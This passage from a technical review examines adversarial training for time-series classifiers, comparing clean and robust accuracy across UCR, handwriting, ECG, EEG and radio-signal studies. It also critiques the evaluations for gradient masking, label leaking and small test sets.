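Han reports the clearest averages, from training InceptionTime on the 2018 version of the archive. InceptionTime is a deep network that applies filters of several lengths to a series at once. Adversarial training lowered its mean clean accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 82.3% to 80.7%, and raised its accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from 43.7% to 53.8%. On a smaller selection of two datasets from each of the archive's categories, ResNet18 lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy (80.7% to 80.0%) and gained 14.8 points under PGD (49.5% to 64.3%). If all errors are equally serious, adversarial training is therefore worthwhile once about 14% of incoming series are under attack for InceptionTime, or about 4.5% for ResNet18.

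These losses may be small partly because the training was weak. Han used a step size of 0.0005 for the test attacks and 40 PGD steps during training, but does not state the step size for training. If it was also 0.0005, the training attack could move a reading by at most

$$40 \times 0.0005 = 0.02$$

from its starting point, which is a fifth of the budget used in the tests. The test attacks apparently ran for 1,000 steps, enough to cross the whole budget. In that case, 1.6 points would be the cost of training at a budget of about 0.02. Training at the full 0.1 might cost considerably more, and might also give more robustness. With a larger training step, this objection disappears.

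*Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, a doctoral thesis by Ismail Fawaz (2020), provides separate evidence that the loss is real. It compared ordinary adversarial training with AdvProp, a variant developed for images, on 85 UCR datasets. AdvProp changes the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. Attacked series can shift these statistics. Suppose a feature averages 2 on original series and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an equal mix, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation 1.41, so after normalisation the original series average −0.71 and the attacked ones +0.71. The later layers then have to process two separate groups. AdvProp gives each group its own normalisation layers, so that both average 0, and shares all the other weights.

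Ordinary adversarial training gave significantly lower clean accuracy than AdvProp. AdvProp avoided the loss but did not significantly improve on normal training, although it had for images. Ismail Fawaz presents these comparisons as scatter plots, without giving the average loss in percentage points, and did not measure accuracy under attack. AdvProp might well sacrifice robustness, because it classifies test inputs with the normalisation layers for original data, and the network never learned to handle attacked series with those layers. It uses them because nobody can tell in advance which inputs an attacker has altered.

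### Differences between datasets

Rathore and colleagues give results for each of 54 datasets, all with more than two classes. They fine-tuned normally trained ResNets for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training set) on the original series and precomputed FGSM examples. The quartiles below, calculated from their figures at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, show how much the results vary across datasets.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
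|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no attack | 74.2% | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Original network under BIM | 0% | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned network under BIM | 36.7% | 54.9% | 77.6% |

Accuracy under BIM rose on every dataset, but the gains ranged widely. It rose from 0% to 80.2% on OSULeaf, but only from 94% to 95.3% on synthetic_control. Gains were small on synthetic_control and Two_Patterns because the original networks already resisted the attack. They were also small on Phoneme, InlineSkate and Meat, but there the fine-tuned networks were still less than 7% accurate under BIM. Mean accuracy obscures these differences between datasets. The original networks averaged 16% under BIM because a few datasets were naturally resistant, although accuracy was below 2% on half of the datasets.

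Rathore and colleagues do not report the fine-tuned networks' clean accuracy, so their results do not show how much of it was lost. They do suggest an upper limit. If an attack never corrects a mistake, a network must be at least as accurate on unaltered series as it is under FGSM. The loss of clean accuracy is then at most

$$A_{\text{original}}(\text{no attack}) - A_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\text{FGSM}),$$

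where $A$ is accuracy. This limit is 1.4 points for ECG5000 and 49.7 points for MALLAT, with a median of 10 points across the 54 datasets. For many datasets it is therefore too loose to be of much use.

FaceFour is one dataset where clean accuracy probably fell sharply. The original network was 95.5% accurate without an attack and 70.5% accurate under FGSM. After fine-tuning, it was 54.5% accurate under both FGSM and BIM. BIM is the stronger attack but did no more damage, so probably neither attack changed many predictions and the fine-tuned network was already misclassifying many of the unaltered series.

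Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *Improving Robustness of time series classifier with Neural ODE guided gradient based data augmentation*, reported clean accuracy for each dataset and found almost no losses. They trained the same ResNet design on eight UCR datasets, using perturbations that move each reading in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The size of each move depends on how steeply the series is rising or falling at that point, up to a maximum of 0.33, so flat stretches hardly change. For comparison, they trained networks on perturbations of the same size with random signs.

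| Dataset | Clean, normal training | Clean, gradient signs | Clean, random signs | BIM, normal training | BIM, gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CricketX | 79.0% | 79.5% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 72.1% |
| CricketZ | 81.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% | 16.2% | 37.2% |
| 50Words | 73.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 8.8% | 53.0% |
| UWaveGestureLibraryX | 78.0% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 11.1% | 55.1% |
| UWaveGestureLibraryY | 66.7% | 67.1% | 65.0% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
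| InsectWingbeatSound | 50.6% | 53.5% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| Adiac | 83.1% | 83.6% | 81.1% | 1.5% | 25.8% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 0.4% | 31.7% |

With gradient signs, clean accuracy rose on seven datasets, by up to 2.9 points, and stayed at 100% on the eighth. With random signs, it fell on seven of the eight, and the average across all eight fell by 1.5 points. So the improvement did not come simply from having more training series. This result fits the view that attacked series are especially useful extra data, at least for perturbations of this kind. However, Sarkar and colleagues report no repeated runs, and random starting weights could easily account for differences of a few tenths of a point.

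Their accuracies under BIM are less reliable because they tested on attacked series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published, and those attacks targeted the original, normally trained networks. An attacker with access to the new networks would probably lower their accuracy further, as in the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

Ordinary data augmentation also has mixed effects on UCR datasets. Ismail Fawaz enlarged the training sets with synthetic series, each a weighted average of similar real ones. This lowered ResNet's accuracy on 30 of the 85 datasets and did not significantly improve it overall. Some of the variation under adversarial training may therefore come from adding altered series of any kind.

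### Training against a one-step attack

On Meat, the fine-tuned network of Rathore and colleagues resisted FGSM but nearly always failed under BIM. The gap between its results under the two attacks was about 92 points, the largest among the 54 datasets, followed by gaps of 60 points on OliveOil and 53 on Adiac. The gap was more than 20 points on 16 datasets and at most 5 on another 20, so training against a one-step attack often gave some protection against a stronger one, but not reliably.

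A network can resist FGSM without being robust. Suppose that an attacker shifts a reading upwards by $\delta$, with $0 \le \delta \le 0.1$, and that the loss is

$$L(\delta) = 0.1 + 880\,\delta\,(0.1 - \delta).$$

At $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.1 and the network gives the true class a probability of about 0.9. At $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is 2.3 and the probability is about 0.1. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves directly from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 0.1$ and misses the peak in the loss between them. BIM with a step of 0.05, the size that Rathore and colleagues used, reaches that peak in its first step. This is gradient masking, in which an attack guided by gradients fails although successful perturbations exist within the budget.

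Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches, so it can produce a curve like this one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows mathematically that one-step training allows a solution of this kind, in which the loss is no longer close to linear. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes the apparent robustness from one-step training mainly to gradient masking.

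Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against a one-step attack that pushes each image towards its least likely class. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, training raised accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. It gave almost no protection against a stronger, iterative version of the attack, under which accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a normally trained network. Training also lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

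In those experiments, the program recomputed the attacks as the network changed, so training could reduce the loss by distorting the network's gradients. Rathore and colleagues computed the training attacks once and kept them fixed, so the same explanation cannot quite apply to their results. Their networks had to learn only one shifted copy of each series. A network can classify that copy correctly and still misclassify other points within the budget, which would be enough to explain the result for Meat.

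Even the accuracies under BIM may be too high. With ten steps of 0.05, each reading can change only by 0, ±0.05 or ±0.1. An attack with smaller steps or several random starts might find perturbations that this one missed.

### When accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy

On 13 of the 54 datasets, the fine-tuned network was more accurate under FGSM than the original network had been on unaltered series. On OliveOil, for instance, the original network's clean accuracy was 86.7%, and the fine-tuned network was 90% accurate under attack. Six of the 13 datasets contain outlines of finger bones.

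Fine-tuning may simply have raised clean accuracy. This is very likely for DiatomSizeReduction, which has only 16 training series. The original network's clean accuracy was 30.1%, and the fine-tuned network reached 92.2% under FGSM and 89.9% under BIM. The dataset is easy to classify. Ismail Fawaz notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier is 97% accurate on it, and synthetic training series alone raised ResNet's accuracy from 30% to 96%. The original network had overfitted, and the additional series probably corrected that.

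The same explanation is less convincing for UWaveGestureLibraryY, where accuracy under FGSM was 5.7 points higher than the original clean accuracy. If FGSM corrected no mistakes, clean accuracy must have risen by at least that much. Sarkar and colleagues raised clean accuracy on this dataset by only 0.4 points, using the same network design but different training perturbations.

Another possible explanation is label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues discovered in their ImageNet experiments. Networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM images much more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the true class to compute its perturbation, and with a single step the result is so regular that a network can learn to recognise the class from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true class. Kurakin and colleagues also found the effect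 in an earlier network for handwritten digits, where it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test images.

The effect may have a more general cause, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports it in attacks that did not use the true class. At some perturbation sizes, the gradient at the attacked image pointed slightly against the gradient at the original image. A single large step could then overshoot the peak of the loss and make the image easier to classify. Replacing the true class with the network's prediction, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend, may therefore not always prevent the effect.

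Rathore and colleagues used the true class in their attacks, so label leaking was possible. If leaking disappears when an attack takes several steps, accuracy should drop again under BIM. On nine of the 13 datasets, accuracy under BIM was below the original clean accuracy. It fell from 90% to 30% on OliveOil and from 81.1% to 52% on SmallKitchenAppliances. This fits label leaking, but it would also happen if clean accuracy had risen and BIM was the stronger attack.

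On the remaining four datasets (ChlorineConcentration, DiatomSizeReduction, DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup and MiddlePhalanxTW), the fine-tuned network was more accurate under BIM than the original was without an attack. On all but DiatomSizeReduction, this may be because the test attacks targeted the original network. On DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, the fine-tuned network was 93.5% accurate under BIM and 90.5% under FGSM. Ten-step BIM should normally do at least as much damage as one-step FGSM, but this need not hold if both target a different network. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative attacks transfer less well between networks than one-step attacks.

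The reported accuracy of 87.8% under BIM on ChlorineConcentration is also hard to believe if the attacks targeted the fine-tuned network. Belkhouja and Doppa found series from different classes in this dataset within 0.3 of each other in the L2 norm. A shift of 0.1 at all 166 readings has an L2 norm of $0.1\sqrt{166} \approx 1.29$, more than four times that distance, so an attacker might be able to turn a series into a near copy of one from another class. Unless such close pairs are rare, no classifier could be 87.8% accurate under every permitted perturbation.

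Label leaking would also be easier if the attacks were computed on the original network, because the same fixed rule, which depends directly on the true class, would generate the perturbations in both training and testing. During 1,500 epochs of fine-tuning, a network could learn which patterns of small shifts go with which class, then use them at test time. BIM perturbations from the original network might share some of these patterns, so this kind of label leaking could explain more of the 13 cases than label leaking from attacks on the new network.

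To separate the explanations, someone would need to measure the fine-tuned networks' clean accuracy and attack them directly with a method that doesn't use the true class. Until then, the upper limits on the loss of clean accuracy are also uncertain, because they assume that an attack never makes a series easier to classify, and label leaking can make it easier.

### Averaging networks with random augmentation

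Because adversarial training takes so long, Han looked for a faster defence. The proposed method trains six copies of a network and averages their outputs. One copy receives the unchanged series, and each of the others receives the series altered in a different way: adding uniform noise, adding Gaussian noise, setting random readings to zero, setting random segments to zero, or smoothing. A simpler version uses a single network and randomly chooses one of these alterations, or none, each time.

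| | InceptionTime: clean | Under PGD | Training time | ResNet18: clean | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 82.3% | 43.7% | 1 | 80.7% | 49.5% | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 53.8% | 22 | 80.0% | 64.3% | 38 |
| One randomly altered network | 62.1% | 54.3% | 1.3 | 61.8% | 48.1% | 1.2 |
| Average of six networks | 83.9% | 55.9% | 6.5 | 85.6% | 66.8% | 6.1 |

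(Training times are multiples of the time for normal training of the same network.)

On these figures, the average of six is better than adversarial training in every column, but its higher clean accuracy may come entirely from averaging. Ismail Fawaz found that averaging ten ResNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave significantly better accuracy than a single one. For InceptionTime, all five altered networks had lower clean accuracy (75.2% to 81.3%) than the unaltered one. A fairer test would compare six altered networks with six adversarially trained ones, though the adversarial training would take far longer.

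The difference in robustness is also small for InceptionTime. The average of six was 2.1 points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD, but 3.4 points less accurate under BIM. Han describes both attacks with the same budget, step size and small random start, so they should give nearly the same result, but the adversarially trained network was 57.7% accurate under BIM and 53.8% under PGD. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the 2.1-point lead under PGD, so the lead is weak evidence that the average of six is more robust. For ResNet18, the average of six was more accurate than adversarial training under all six attacks Han tried.

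A more serious question is whether the attacks took account of the randomness. Four of the six networks alter their input at random. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets the gradient for one particular alteration, and the network then applies a different one to the attacked series. Han's theoretical argument for the defence relies on this mismatch. An attacker who knows about the defence can instead average the gradient over $K$ random alterations $A_1, \dots, A_K$:

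$$g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(\theta, A_k(x'), y\big).$$

This technique, known as expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many alterations to find a direction that raises the loss for most of them. If the gradient at one reading is normally distributed across alterations, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, a single alteration gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging over 100 alterations reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the correct sign 98% of the time, but each step takes 100 times as much computation. To attack the average of six networks, the attacker would also have to compute the loss from their averaged output.

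Han does not describe such an attack. The study repeated measurements five times to allow for randomness, but only for clean accuracy and a related score. The PGD attack may still have done some averaging incidentally. If it used a new random alteration at each of 1,000 steps of 0.0005, each step would move the reading in the example in the correct direction 58% of the time and in the wrong direction 42% of the time. The expected shift would be about 0.08, most of the budget. FGSM has only one step to find the correct sign, so its results for this defence are less trustworthy. An attack that averages deliberately could show how robust random defences are. Without one, their robustness figures are best treated as overestimates.

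The clearest advantage of the six-network method is its training time, which was less than a third of that of adversarial training for InceptionTime and less than a sixth for ResNet18. However, every prediction requires running all six networks. Adversarial training can also be much faster than Han's version. Rathore and colleagues needed just one extra gradient computation per training series, after which each epoch took about twice as long because the training set had doubled, though the results for Meat show the risk of saving time this way.

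### Other recent defences

Some methods are meant to give robustness without training the classifier on attacked series. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, tested three self-supervised encoders, which learn from unlabelled series how to turn each one into features that a classifier then uses to predict the class. Across 128 UCR datasets at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the accuracy of one encoder, TS2Vec, fell by at most 8% under any of five attacks. Kroll attributes this to TS2Vec's training, which compares features at individual time points as well as over longer stretches.

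BIM did far more damage to the normally trained ResNets of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. A difference this large, without any adversarial training, could be due to gradient masking. One of Kroll's attacks needs no gradients, which partly guards against this problem. But it adds the same perturbation to every series, so it is much weaker than an attack tailored to each one.

*On Defensive Mechanisms against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Timeseries Classification* (Abdu-Aguye, 2025) proposes adding a small network that repairs the classifier's internal features after an attack distorts them. The thesis reports that this defence outperforms adversarial training, and its tests include attackers who know about the repair network.

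Adversarial training can be very effective against a narrower threat. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) trained InceptionTime on examples from an attack designed to produce smooth perturbations. After training, the attack succeeded less often on 122 of 128 datasets and failed completely on 72, but the paper does not report how the training affected clean accuracy.

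## Varying the strength of training on one dataset

The UCR datasets differ in training-set size, series length and type of classes, so comparing results across them cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training. A cleaner comparison keeps the data and network the same and changes only the strength of adversarial training. Researchers have done this by enlarging the perturbation budget of the training attack or by giving robustness more weight in the loss. TRADES includes a parameter for this weight.

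### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES around their division of errors into natural and boundary error. Its usual form is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered series. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

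$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The second term therefore measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction within the budget. The weight $\beta$, which most papers write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much that movement counts.

Suppose a network gives the true class of a two-class problem a probability of 0.9, and an attack reduces this to 0.3. The cross-entropy on the clean input is 0.105, and the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is 0.794. A second network that ignores its input and always gives both classes 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693 and a divergence of zero.

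| Weight $\beta$ | Loss of the accurate, fragile network | Loss of the constant network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 8.05 | 0.69 |

Above a weight of about 0.74, the constant network has the lower loss, although it is useless as a classifier. Real training can usually find a better network than either, but a large enough weight will always favor stable predictions over correct ones.

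The true label appears only in the first term. If a network misclassifies a series and its prediction does not change under attack, the second term is zero, whereas the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues would penalise the mistake. The network can also reduce the second term by becoming less confident about the original series, which moves that prediction closer to the one it makes under attack.

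The attack inside TRADES is PGD with the divergence in place of the usual loss. It cannot start from the original series, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. The program therefore adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the series first.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight given to robustness in training on image datasets. On CIFAR10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7%, a gain of about four points for each point lost. Raising it further, from 1 to 5, lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. The loss in clean accuracy can vary by dataset. On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

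### Seven weights on handwritten characters

Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of experiment on Character Trajectories, a time-series dataset. Each series records a pen writing one character on a tablet, and the classifier must decide which of 20 characters it is. A series has 206 time points, each with values for the pen's horizontal movement, vertical movement and force on the tablet. The researchers used 1,383 series for training, 606 for validation and 869 for testing.

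They normalised the data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and trained every robust network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, three times the budget of most UCR experiments. They then measured robust accuracy at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, in steps of 0.05, under five attacks:

- the worst of 100 random perturbations;
- FGSM with 100 random restarts;
- PGD with 100 steps and ten random restarts;
- the boundary attack, which sees only the predicted class and walks along the decision boundary towards the original series;
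- SIMBA, which sees the predicted probabilities and tries moving each value up or down by the full budget.

The PGD attack took 100 steps of $2\varepsilon/100$, which together could cover twice the budget $\varepsilon$, enough to reach any permitted value from any starting point. The attacks used the true labels so that they would not accidentally correct the classifier's mistakes.

| Training | Clean accuracy, test series | Test errors (of 869) | Clean accuracy, training series |
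|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.16% | 16 | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 95.40% | 40 | 99.13% |
| TRADES, weight 0.01 | 95.63% | 38 | 99.49% |
| TRADES, weight 0.05 | 97.47% | 22 | 99.71% |
| TRADES, weight 0.1 | 97.70% | 20 | 99.42% |
| TRADES, weight 0.5 | 95.86% | 36 | 99.13% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 95.05% | 43 | 98.77% |
| TRADES, weight 5 | 90.10% | 86 | 96.02% |
| TRADES, weight 10 | 88.61% | 99 | 92.99% |

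Under the strongest attack, the accuracy of the normally trained network fell almost to zero. Adversarial training and TRADES with a weight of 1 made the network much more robust but lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Siddiqui and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget, and the curves are generally higher for larger weights. From 0.1 upwards, each increase in the weight reduced clean accuracy and generally increased robustness, as on CIFAR10.

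Accuracy on unaltered training series suggests that the drop in clean accuracy has different causes at different weights. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on test series but only 0.9 on training series, so the network still learned nearly all its training examples but generalised from them less well. With a weight of 10, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on test series and 7.0 on training series. Poor generalisation cannot explain most of that drop, because the network also misclassified more of the series it had trained on. More training data would probably help in the first case. In the second, either the loss function rewards stability at the expense of some correct predictions, or training stopped before reaching a better solution.

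### What 869 test series can resolve

The test set has 869 series, so each one accounts for $100/869 = 0.115$ percentage points of accuracy. The difference between normal training (98.16%) and TRADES with a weight of 0.1 (97.70%) is therefore four series, and the difference between normal and adversarial training (95.40%) is 24.

Whether such a difference could be luck depends on how many series only one of the two networks classifies correctly. If the networks are equally good, each of those series is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The evidence against TRADES at 0.1 is strongest if it made the same 16 mistakes as the normally trained network and four more. All four tosses would then have gone the same way, which happens by chance one time in eight. With any other overlap between the mistakes, a difference this large would be even more likely to arise by chance, so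 this test set cannot show that a weight of 0.1 lowers clean accuracy.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training is much clearer. Even if the two networks had no mistakes in common, the series that only one of them misclassified would split 40 to 16, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Adversarial training and TRADES with a weight of 1 differ by three series, too few to distinguish their clean accuracy.

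These calculations account only for the random choice of characters in the test set. Training is also random, because the network starts from random weights and receives the series in random order. Siddiqui and colleagues report one accuracy for each setting and do not report how much it would vary if they retrained the network.

### The dip at the smallest weight

TRADES made 38 mistakes with a weight of 0.01, even though a weight that small should make it close to normal training. Raising the weight to 0.05 reduced the mistakes to 22, whereas a smooth trade-off would have increased them.

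A weight of 0.01 has more effect than its size suggests, because late in training the cross-entropy is close to zero while the divergence can be very large. If an attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the divergence is 9.2. Multiplied by 0.01, that is almost as large as the cross-entropy of a prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.9. This could explain some loss at 0.01, but it doesn't explain why the loss is smaller at 0.05.

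The choice of test series doesn't explain the dip very well either. If the two networks shared no mistakes, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and less often if they shared some. The remaining explanation is variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR10 typically varied by less than half a point between runs, but they had 50,000 training images. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found larger differences on CIFAR-100. Two networks trained with identical settings and different random seeds had clean accuracies of 53.6% and 55.9%. That 2.3-point gap is wider than the 1.8 points between the two weights on Character Trajectories. Several runs at each weight would settle the matter, but for now the dip is better read as noise than as a property of TRADES.

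A more serious concern is that small weights can make a network look more robust than it is. Of the same two networks, the one with the higher clean accuracy also had the higher accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, at 28.7% against 24.4%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, its accuracy was 10.4%, against 20.3% for the other. Its apparent robustness was partly due to gradient masking, and an attack that uses no gradients exposed most of the masking. Li and colleagues saw this in all ten runs of every setting they tried with a weight of 1, and in at most one run in ten with a weight of 6.

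Five of the seven weights on Character Trajectories are 1 or less, so PGD alone could have made the networks trained with them look more robust than they are. The boundary attack and SIMBA use no gradients, so they give some protection against this error. However, the boundary attack looks for a small L2 perturbation, and Siddiqui and colleagues had to discard any result that exceeded the L∞ budget, which makes the attack a weaker check.

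### A denoising layer

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested an addition to the network itself. Researchers working on images had noticed that an attack makes a network's internal features noisier, and had added layers that smooth them. The version here replaces the feature vector $h_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$\tilde h_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} h_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{a(h_i)\cdot b(h_j)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

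Here $a$ and $b$ are learned functions that turn each feature vector into $d$ numbers, so that similar positions get large weights. If a pen stroke produces similar features at many time points, averaging them should cancel some of the disturbance that the attack adds to each. The network has one such layer before every pooling layer.

| Training | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
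| Normal | 98.16% | 97.35% |
| Adversarial training | 95.40% | 94.71% |
| TRADES, weight 0.01 | 95.63% | 97.93% |
| TRADES, weight 0.05 | 97.47% | 98.39% |
| TRADES, weight 0.1 | 97.70% | 97.81% |
| TRADES, weight 0.5 | 95.86% | 90.10% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 95.05% | 95.05% |
| TRADES, weight 10 | 88.61% | 87.46% |

(All figures are clean accuracy on the test series.)

The layer slightly reduced clean accuracy and robustness after both normal and adversarial training. With TRADES at a weight of 1, it left clean accuracy unchanged and improved robustness. With a weight of 0.05, the network made two fewer mistakes than the normally trained one without the layer, a difference far too small to count as an improvement.

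At a weight of 0.5, the layer apparently caused the network to misclassify 50 more test series, but raising the weight to 1 corrected 43 of them. Accuracy on the training series at 0.5 was only 89.1%, lower than on the test series, so the network had probably not trained properly. The layer's most consistent effect may be to make training less reliable, since Siddiqui and colleagues also report that networks with the layer often failed to converge at weights above 1. They give no accuracy for a weight of 5.

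### One writer and one pen

A single dataset can show how the trade-off changes with the weight, but not how much clean accuracy other datasets would lose. Character Trajectories is unusually uniform. One person wrote all 2,858 characters, each in a single stroke (Williams, 2006, *Character Trajectories*). The recordings are smoothed, and each is shifted in time to match the average speed profile. The normally trained network could therefore reach 98% accuracy with little fine detail, and adversarial training may have had less useful information to suppress than it would with many writers or noisy sensors.

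Siddiqui and colleagues found "consistent" results on several other datasets but lacked the space to publish figures for them. Comparing their accuracies with other work on the same characters requires care, because the documentation page *CharacterTrajectories* describes a version with 1,422 training and 1,436 test series.

### Changing the training budget instead

Later experiments varied the training budget on other kinds of signal. In *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks for ECG*, Ma and Liang (2021) trained a convolutional network to sort heart recordings into nine classes, using 5,905 recordings from the CPSC2018 dataset. They scaled each signal to between −1 and 1, trained on an equal mix of original and attacked recordings, and tested with 100-step PGD on 450 recordings.

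| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 0.005 | Attack at 0.01 | Attack at 0.05 | Attack at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 79.6% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.005 | 83.8% | 71.6% | 50.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 82.7% | 75.6% | 63.6% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 73.1% | 61.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.1 | 62.9% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Small budgets raised clean accuracy by three to four percentage points, and large ones lowered it by up to 17. Ma and Liang attribute the rise to the attacked recordings acting as extra training data. This is plausible because the dataset has so few recordings, each up to 33,792 time points long. But the rise at a budget of 0.005 amounts to only 19 more recordings classified correctly, which could still be chance if the two networks made mostly different mistakes.

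No network in the table was the most robust at every budget. The one trained at 0.1 was the most accurate under the largest attacks, but under an attack of 0.01 it was 13 points less accurate than the one trained at 0.01, because it misclassified so many recordings even when they were unaltered. Training at the largest conceivable budget is therefore a poor precaution against small attacks. In these recordings, perturbations above 0.01 were visible.

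On MIT-BIH, a dataset of single heartbeats, the same researchers found that networks trained at larger budgets lost less clean accuracy but were also less robust, which looks paradoxical. Normal training gave 93.8% clean accuracy, while adversarial training at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave 91.2%, 91.9% and 93.2%. Under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the three adversarially trained networks were 64.7%, 45.8% and 13.5% accurate.

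As in Han's experiments, the training attack may have been too weak. If it used the default step size of 0.01, its ten steps could move a reading by at most 0.1. A network trained at a budget of 0.3 would then have faced perturbations closer to random noise.

Results on radio signals are more regular. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained networks to recognise 24 types of modulation, the ways a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. They set the attack budget relative to signal strength. Their weaker training attack, at 20 decibels, corresponds roughly to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a normalised series, and their stronger one, at 15 decibels, to about 0.18. For a fairly simple convolutional network, clean accuracy fell from 45.2% with standard training to 37.2% with the weaker attack and 32.4% with the stronger one. Accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 2.0% to 13.7%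 and 21.4%, respectively. For a ResNet, however, the stronger training did not increase robustness further, and Maroto and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted.

In a smaller experiment with 11 types, most of the accuracy loss was in two pairs of classes. After adversarial training, the network could no longer distinguish one of these pairs, QAM16 and QAM64, which encode data as points on a grid of 16 or 64 positions. The researchers believe that the permitted perturbation was large enough to turn one type into the other. If so, no choice of weight or training method could have separated them at that budget, and the overall accuracy does not show that the loss is close to total for some classes and slight for the rest.

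## Experiments on brain and heart signals

Unlike most UCR datasets, electrical recordings of the brain and heart often have several channels and thousands of time points, and the signal varies from person to person and from day to day. These differences matter for adversarial training. Some researchers report clean accuracy before and after adversarial training on such recordings. Others report only accuracy under attack, or a single score that combines it with clean accuracy, and these figures can be misleading.

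### Adversarial training on EEG

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp through electrodes. Some brain–computer interfaces classify the recording to identify which movement a person is imagining, a task called motor imagery. In *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) tested adversarial training on five EEG datasets with three convolutional networks, repeating each experiment three times. They scaled the budget to the signal's standard deviation, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets an attacker change each reading by up to 1% of that standard deviation. Two of their results for training on FGSM examples show how much the loss of clean accuracy can vary.

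| | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | PGD, normal training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes, EEGNet | 60.78% | 56.71% | 35.92% | 49.02% |
| Two classes, ShallowCNN | 73.58% | 73.75% | 44.39% | 64.65% |

The four-class data come from the public contest BCI Competition IV. Nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue while 22 electrodes took 250 readings a second. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG, by 4.1 points and raised its accuracy under PGD by 13.1. If all errors are equally serious, this trade is worthwhile once about 24% of trials (single recordings of an imagined movement) are attacked. On the two-class data, from 60 people, ShallowCNN gained 20 points under PGD without losing any clean accuracy, so adversarial training was the better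 choice however rare attacks are.

A budget of 0.01 is a tenth of the usual UCR budget, but a four-second EEG trial from 22 electrodes has far more readings to alter, 22,000 in total. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each reading by 0.01 can shift a weighted sum of the readings by $220m$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. Changing 500 readings by the UCR budget of 0.1 can shift the sum by only $50m$.

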